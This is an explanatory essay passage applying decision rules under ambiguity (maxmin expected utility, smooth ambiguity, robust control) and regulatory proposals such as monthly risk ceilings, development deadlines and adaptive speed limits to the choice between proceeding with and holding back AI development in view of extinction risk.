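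Bets on coloured balls show why someone might use maxmin expected utility. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if it is below one half, black is the better bet in that urn. Maxmin expected utility does explain it, because it judges a bet on either colour by the lowest probability that colour might have.

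Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people choose in this way if their preferences satisfy five conditions. The caution comes from the condition that someone who finds two gambles equally good must find a mixture of them at least as good. For example, a person betting on the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to pick a colour, which gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of colours in the urn.

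In the running example, Proceed has an expected utility of 6.75 if the extinction risk is 0.38% and 6.09 if it is 10%. Hold back gives 6.39, which is higher than the lower of these values, so the planner holds back. The decision depends only on whether the top of the range is above 5.6%, so a planner with a range of 0.38–5% would proceed.

The planner may also be unsure about growth. Suppose the chance of rapid growth, if people survive, could be as low as 20% instead of 70 in 97. The break-even risk would then fall to 1.6%. If the top of the extinction range were 4%, this pessimism about growth would be enough to make the planner hold back. But people who think AI is powerful enough to be very dangerous usually also think it could cause rapid growth, so combining the highest extinction risk with the lowest chance of rapid growth may produce a forecast that nobody believes. The planner should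 therefore collect complete forecasts instead of a separate range for each outcome.

Unlike maximin, this rule still gives an answer when both options carry some extinction risk. Suppose holding back carries a 0 to 8% chance of extinction because a rival may then build AI, and going ahead would stop the rival. At 8%, Hold back scores 0.92 × 6.39 = 5.88 and Proceed scores 6.09, so the planner proceeds. Using a range of probabilities for the risk from AI while treating holding back as safe biases the comparison towards holding back.

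*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines this rule with a stricter test. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. Proceed passes if the range is 0.38–5%, but neither option passes if it is 0.38–10%, because Proceed is better at the low risks in that range and Hold back is better at the high ones. In that case, a planner who holds back can't claim that the evidence requires it, only that they have chosen to be cautious.

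### Softening the worst case

Two other models make the planner cautious without basing the decision on the worst probability alone. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the planner takes a weighted average across forecasts, but first transforms each forecast's expected utility so that low values count for more. One common transformation replaces expected utility *U* with −exp(−*αU*), where *α* measures dislike of ambiguity.

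Suppose the planner gives equal weight to extinction risks of 0.38%, 3% and 10%, which average 4.5%. The table shows the score of Proceed, converted back into units of utility, and the known extinction risk that would be equally bad. The score of Hold back is 6.39.

| *α* | Score of Proceed | Equivalent known risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6.47 | 4.5% | Proceed |
| 1 | 6.43 | 5.0% | Proceed |
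| 3 | 6.35 | 6.2% | Hold back |
| 10 | 6.20 | 8.4% | Hold back |
| Extremely large | 6.09 | 10% | Hold back |

The planner switches to holding back when *α* is about 1.9. As *α* rises, the result approaches that of maxmin expected utility, but the weights still matter. If the planner gave the 10% forecast only a 5% weight, *α* would have to be much higher for them to hold back.

Robust control, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for economic policy, starts from one best guess. The planner imagines an opponent who can make the probabilities worse, but who pays a penalty that rises as they move away from the best guess. The planner judges each option by the result after the opponent has done its worst, including the penalty. In symbols, the score is the lowest possible value of

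(expected utility under *Q*) + *θ* × (distance from *P* to *Q*),

where *P* is the best guess, *Q* is the opponent's distribution and the distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A lower *θ* makes the opponent's changes cheaper and the planner more cautious.

If the best guess is the running example's 3% and *θ* is 10, the opponent raises the extinction risk to 5.7%, Proceed scores 6.48 and the planner goes ahead. If *θ* is 5, the opponent raises the risk to 10.7%, Proceed scores 6.35 and the planner holds back. But if the best guess is the superforecasters' 0.38%, the opponent raises it only to 1.5% at the same *θ* of 5, and the planner goes ahead. The opponent can't raise a best guess of zero. The method therefore protects against moderate errors, but a planner whose initial estimate of extinction risk is far too low will still be far too confident.

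### Who chooses the range

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem starts from a person's choices and derives a set of probabilities that explains them. A planner who doesn't yet know what to choose has to pick the set first, and so can't use the theorem to decide which probabilities to include.

This gives a lot of power to whoever selects the forecasters. Under maxmin expected utility, one person who says 50% can make the planner hold back, even if a hundred others say 0.1%. Yampolskiy's 99% would rule out Proceed for the log-utility planner too. Leaving out extreme forecasts avoids this, but choosing to leave out everyone above 5% amounts to choosing Proceed.

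A sensible procedure would be to choose the experts and the rule for excluding extreme answers before seeing how either affects the decision. All the forecasters should also answer the same question, unlike those behind the 0.38–10% range. These steps make manipulation harder, but they can't show that the true probability is in the range.

### A monthly limit on risk

Regulators could also set a maximum acceptable risk and let companies develop AI as long as they stay below it. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives 1% existential risk per company per month as an example limit. The group wants the government to appoint outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees. The assessors would estimate the risk over a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their answers.

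The 1% comes from a worked example, which assumes that AI would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the example, this period carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed. With regulation, the United States could lower that to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. A 40% risk spread over 18 months and three companies is about 0.95% a month for each company. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only about 0.6% a month.

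The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high" and compares it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that US regulators allow for aircraft. In the running example, three companies at the limit would have a combined hazard of 3% a month, or a 30% risk over a year. They would exceed the planner's break-even risk of 5.6% in less than two months. The group based the limit on what it thinks the United States could achieve while competing with China, so it doesn't show whether the benefits justify the risk.

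Enforcing the limit also requires someone to measure the risk. Assessors would face pressure from companies, and a hostile government could use their subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. The existing outside risk report that the group mentions doesn't give numerical estimates. But a limit on risk rewards companies for using safer methods, unlike a limit on computing power, which affects safe and dangerous work alike.

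### Combining a risk ceiling with a deadline

A strict limit on risk may require a long delay, which a government worried about rivals may not accept. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. In its main scenario, no AI milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. The ceiling limits each of three companies to about a 1.6% monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control, which need not mean extinction.

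Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Gan works out the minimum in four steps:

- Without safety research, the most advanced model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times.
- If a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate, or about 17.2 months in total.
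- Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months.
- The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the central estimate.

This minimum leaves no computing power for developing AI, so Gan also looks for a plan that would work in practice. In this plan, the company does only safety research for the first year, while its computing power grows fourfold. It can then follow its original development path a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

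At 69%, the plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, or to 2% if research is as productive as the central estimate. Customers give up 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss would feel larger at first, because they get no services for the first 30 months, but later services are worth so much more that they make up most of the five-year total.

Gan describes the scenario's figures as "judgments, not estimates". The 75% risk is the AI Futures Project's example, and the central estimate of research productivity comes from assuming that a one-year pause would lower that risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the required productivity stays the same because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. With a full-speed risk of 10%, the 8% would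 become about 0.6%.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less than these results suggest. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan does better because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who cares about total risk could limit it directly.

Fixed limits on computing power, by contrast, let the regulator predict how long development will take but leave the risk uncertain. In Gan's scenario, reserving about 67% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research delays the last milestone by a year. If the safety research achieves nothing, this raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

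Gan's guarantee has to hold at the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, much as a maxmin planner uses the highest extinction risk in their range. Better evidence about safety research would therefore make the guarantee easier to meet. A planner with a break-even risk of 5.6% would still refuse the plan at an 8% risk if holding back were possible and loss of control were as bad as extinction. They might accept it at a 2% risk.

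### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Gan fixes the plan in advance, but a regulator could change the limits as evidence arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns about a technology by using it and by waiting. Expanding its use can reveal dangers but can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator. It may take more risk than the public would want, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

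Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and updates the cap as new evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy they consider, including taxes, has a better worst-case result across everything the company might know or want.

This is because a company with no extra information would expand at least as fast as the regulator wants, so it would go up to the cap. The regulator then gets the same result as if it controlled the technology directly. A company stays below the cap only if it has learned, or expects to learn, something that makes caution worthwhile, and its caution benefits the public too. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. A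 planner who uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule may later have a reason to abandon its policy, as the earlier example of changing plans showed.

The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, but the regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is dangerous. A regulator who starts at 0.38% will set a higher speed limit than one who starts at 10%. Learning from use, like the small trial described earlier, doesn't help if the first sufficiently capable system could kill everyone. The regulator would then have to learn by waiting.

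### What each rule needs

The table compares these rules with expected utility and the two rules from the previous section that give extra weight to bad outcomes. The choices are for the planner with a risk aversion of 2. Where a rule needs a probability, the extinction risk is 3% unless the table gives another figure.

| Rule | What the planner needs | Choice in the running example | How it can fail |
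|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One probability for each outcome | Proceed | The choice is wrong if the true risk is above 5.6% |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, with *x*² | The same, plus a weighting function | Hold back | The planner may abandon their own plans |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | The same, plus a percentage | Hold back | Tiny risks of extinction outweigh any boom |
| Maximin | A list of possible outcomes | Hold back | Both options tie once either could end in extinction |
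| Minimax regret | The result of every option in every case | Hold back | Adding an option or a far-fetched case can change the choice |
| Gardiner's precautionary principle | A realistic threat and gains that matter little | Hold back, if the boom matters little | It gives no answer if the gains matter |
| Maxmin expected utility | A range of probabilities | Hold back, for 0.38–10% | One pessimistic forecast can decide the result |
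| Smooth ambiguity | Weights for the forecasts and a value of *α* | Proceed if *α* is below about 1.9, for risks of 0.38%, 3% and 10% | Nobody knows the right *α* |
| Robust control | A best guess and a penalty *θ* | Proceed if *θ* is 10, hold back if it is 5 | It can't correct a best guess that is far too low |
| Limit of 1% a month | A trusted estimate of the current risk | Proceed, if one company spreads the 3% evenly over more than about three months | Monthly risks add up to a large total |
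| Ceiling with a deadline | A minimum productivity for safety research | Proceed after a delay, if research is productive enough | Unproductive research makes the two promises incompatible |
| Adaptive speed limit | A starting probability and new evidence | Proceed at a pace that depends on the evidence | The first step may be fatal |
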